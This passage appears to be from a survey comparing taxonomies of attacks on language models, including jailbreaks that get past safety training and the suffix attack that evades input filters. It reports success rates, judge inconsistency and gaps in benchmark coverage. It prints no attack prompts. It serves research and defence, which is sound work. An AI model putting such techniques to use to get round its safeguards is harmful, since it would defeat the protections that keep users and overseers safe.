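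Gradients helped only slightly on average. On the five models with available weights, the four attacks that require white-box access turned safe answers into harmful ones for 22.5% of all requests, compared with 21.2% for the black-box attacks. On four of the five models, though, the most successful attack was a white-box one.

An attack can also make a model less harmful. The five white-box models were fairly small, and for 20.3% of requests they answered the plain version harmfully but not the version rewritten by a black-box attack. In some cases the model couldn't decode the rewritten request. This problem rarely matters for image classifiers, because an input that confuses the model still gets a wrong label. With language models, a low success rate may only mean that the model wasn't capable enough to follow the attack.

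### Three recent classifications

Recent surveys classify attacks on language models using different schemes from the three labels. Hong and colleagues reviewed 272 studies in a collection last updated in May 2026. They sort attacks first by the attacker's access to the model and then by how the attack works, and an attack can have several labels. For example, an attack that uses a second language model to search for a prompt falls under both optimisation and assistance by a model. They classify the suffix attack as white-box optimisation.

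They also argue that no label makes two success rates comparable. Each of their results is for a particular combination of model, attack, defence, set of requests and judge (the program that classifies answers as harmful or not). For one attack, they ran the same judge twice on the same saved answers, once with the original request and once with the attacker's rewritten version. The share classified as harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

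Jain and colleagues cover 88 works on multimodal models and give full details of 65. They sort these by the attacker's main goal: 20 works aim at wrong outputs, 21 at getting past safety training, 14 at taking control of what the model does, and 11 at corrupting its training, with one work counted twice. They prefer to sort by goal because the same technique can appear in many kinds of input and many applications. They record access separately: 36 works are black-box, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box, and 9 mix several levels. The distinction between data-dependent and universal attacks appears among the subtypes of these goals. Under wrong outputs, they separate perturbations that the attacker usually computes for each input from patches and patterns that the attacker can reuse. Attacks on safety training have a subtype for universal triggers.

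Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, worked on a much larger scale. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, merged duplicates into 2,521 groups, and arranged these in a taxonomy with 507 end categories. The merging was necessary because papers use different names for the same attack. The suffix attack alone appears under 29 names in 376 papers. Human reviewers found 92% of a sample of 200 classifications correct.

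They then placed the 507 categories in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets are safety training, control of the system and its tools, private information, and the availability of the service. Each technique corresponds to the layer of defence it gets around, such as input filters or the model's trained refusals. Safety training is the target in 377 of the categories, or 74%.

| Classification | Sorted first by | One-shot or iterative | Data-dependent or universal | White-box or black-box |
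|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Access | Partly: fixed prompts, searches and conversations are separate | Only in the description of one subcategory | Yes, at the top level |
| Jain and colleagues | Attacker's goal | No | Yes, as subtypes | Yes, as a separate dimension |
| Iyer and colleagues | Target and technique | No, but search methods have a category of their own | No | Only indirectly, in one technique column |

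Researchers now rarely classify attacks on language models by the number of gradient computations. This label would distinguish few attacks on text, because almost all gradient attacks there are iterative and many other attacks use no gradient. NIST's taxonomy of attackers also omits it.

Iyer and colleagues classify an attack by what it produces, not by how the attacker found it. They therefore count the suffix attack as obfuscation, because the finished suffix is a strange string that gets past input filters. This suits a defender, who sees the string but not the search that produced it. But it also affects their main finding, which is about gaps in testing. The six public benchmarks they compared with the grid cover at most 6 of its 24 cells. None covers the column "Model Internals", which includes techniques such as changing a model's activations while it runs. Yet at least one of the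 benchmarks, HarmBench, tests the suffix attack, and preparing that attack requires the weights of some model. If the grid sorted attacks by the access needed to prepare them, HarmBench would count as a test of white-box attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed still classify attacks by access, but divide it into three parts: what the attacker knows, how many queries the attacker can make, and how accessible the target is. They apply this scheme to 50 papers, only four of which use diffusion models to attack text. For the suffix attack, the scheme could be used to record full knowledge of Vicuna, no knowledge of GPT-4's weights, and the number of messages sent to GPT-4.
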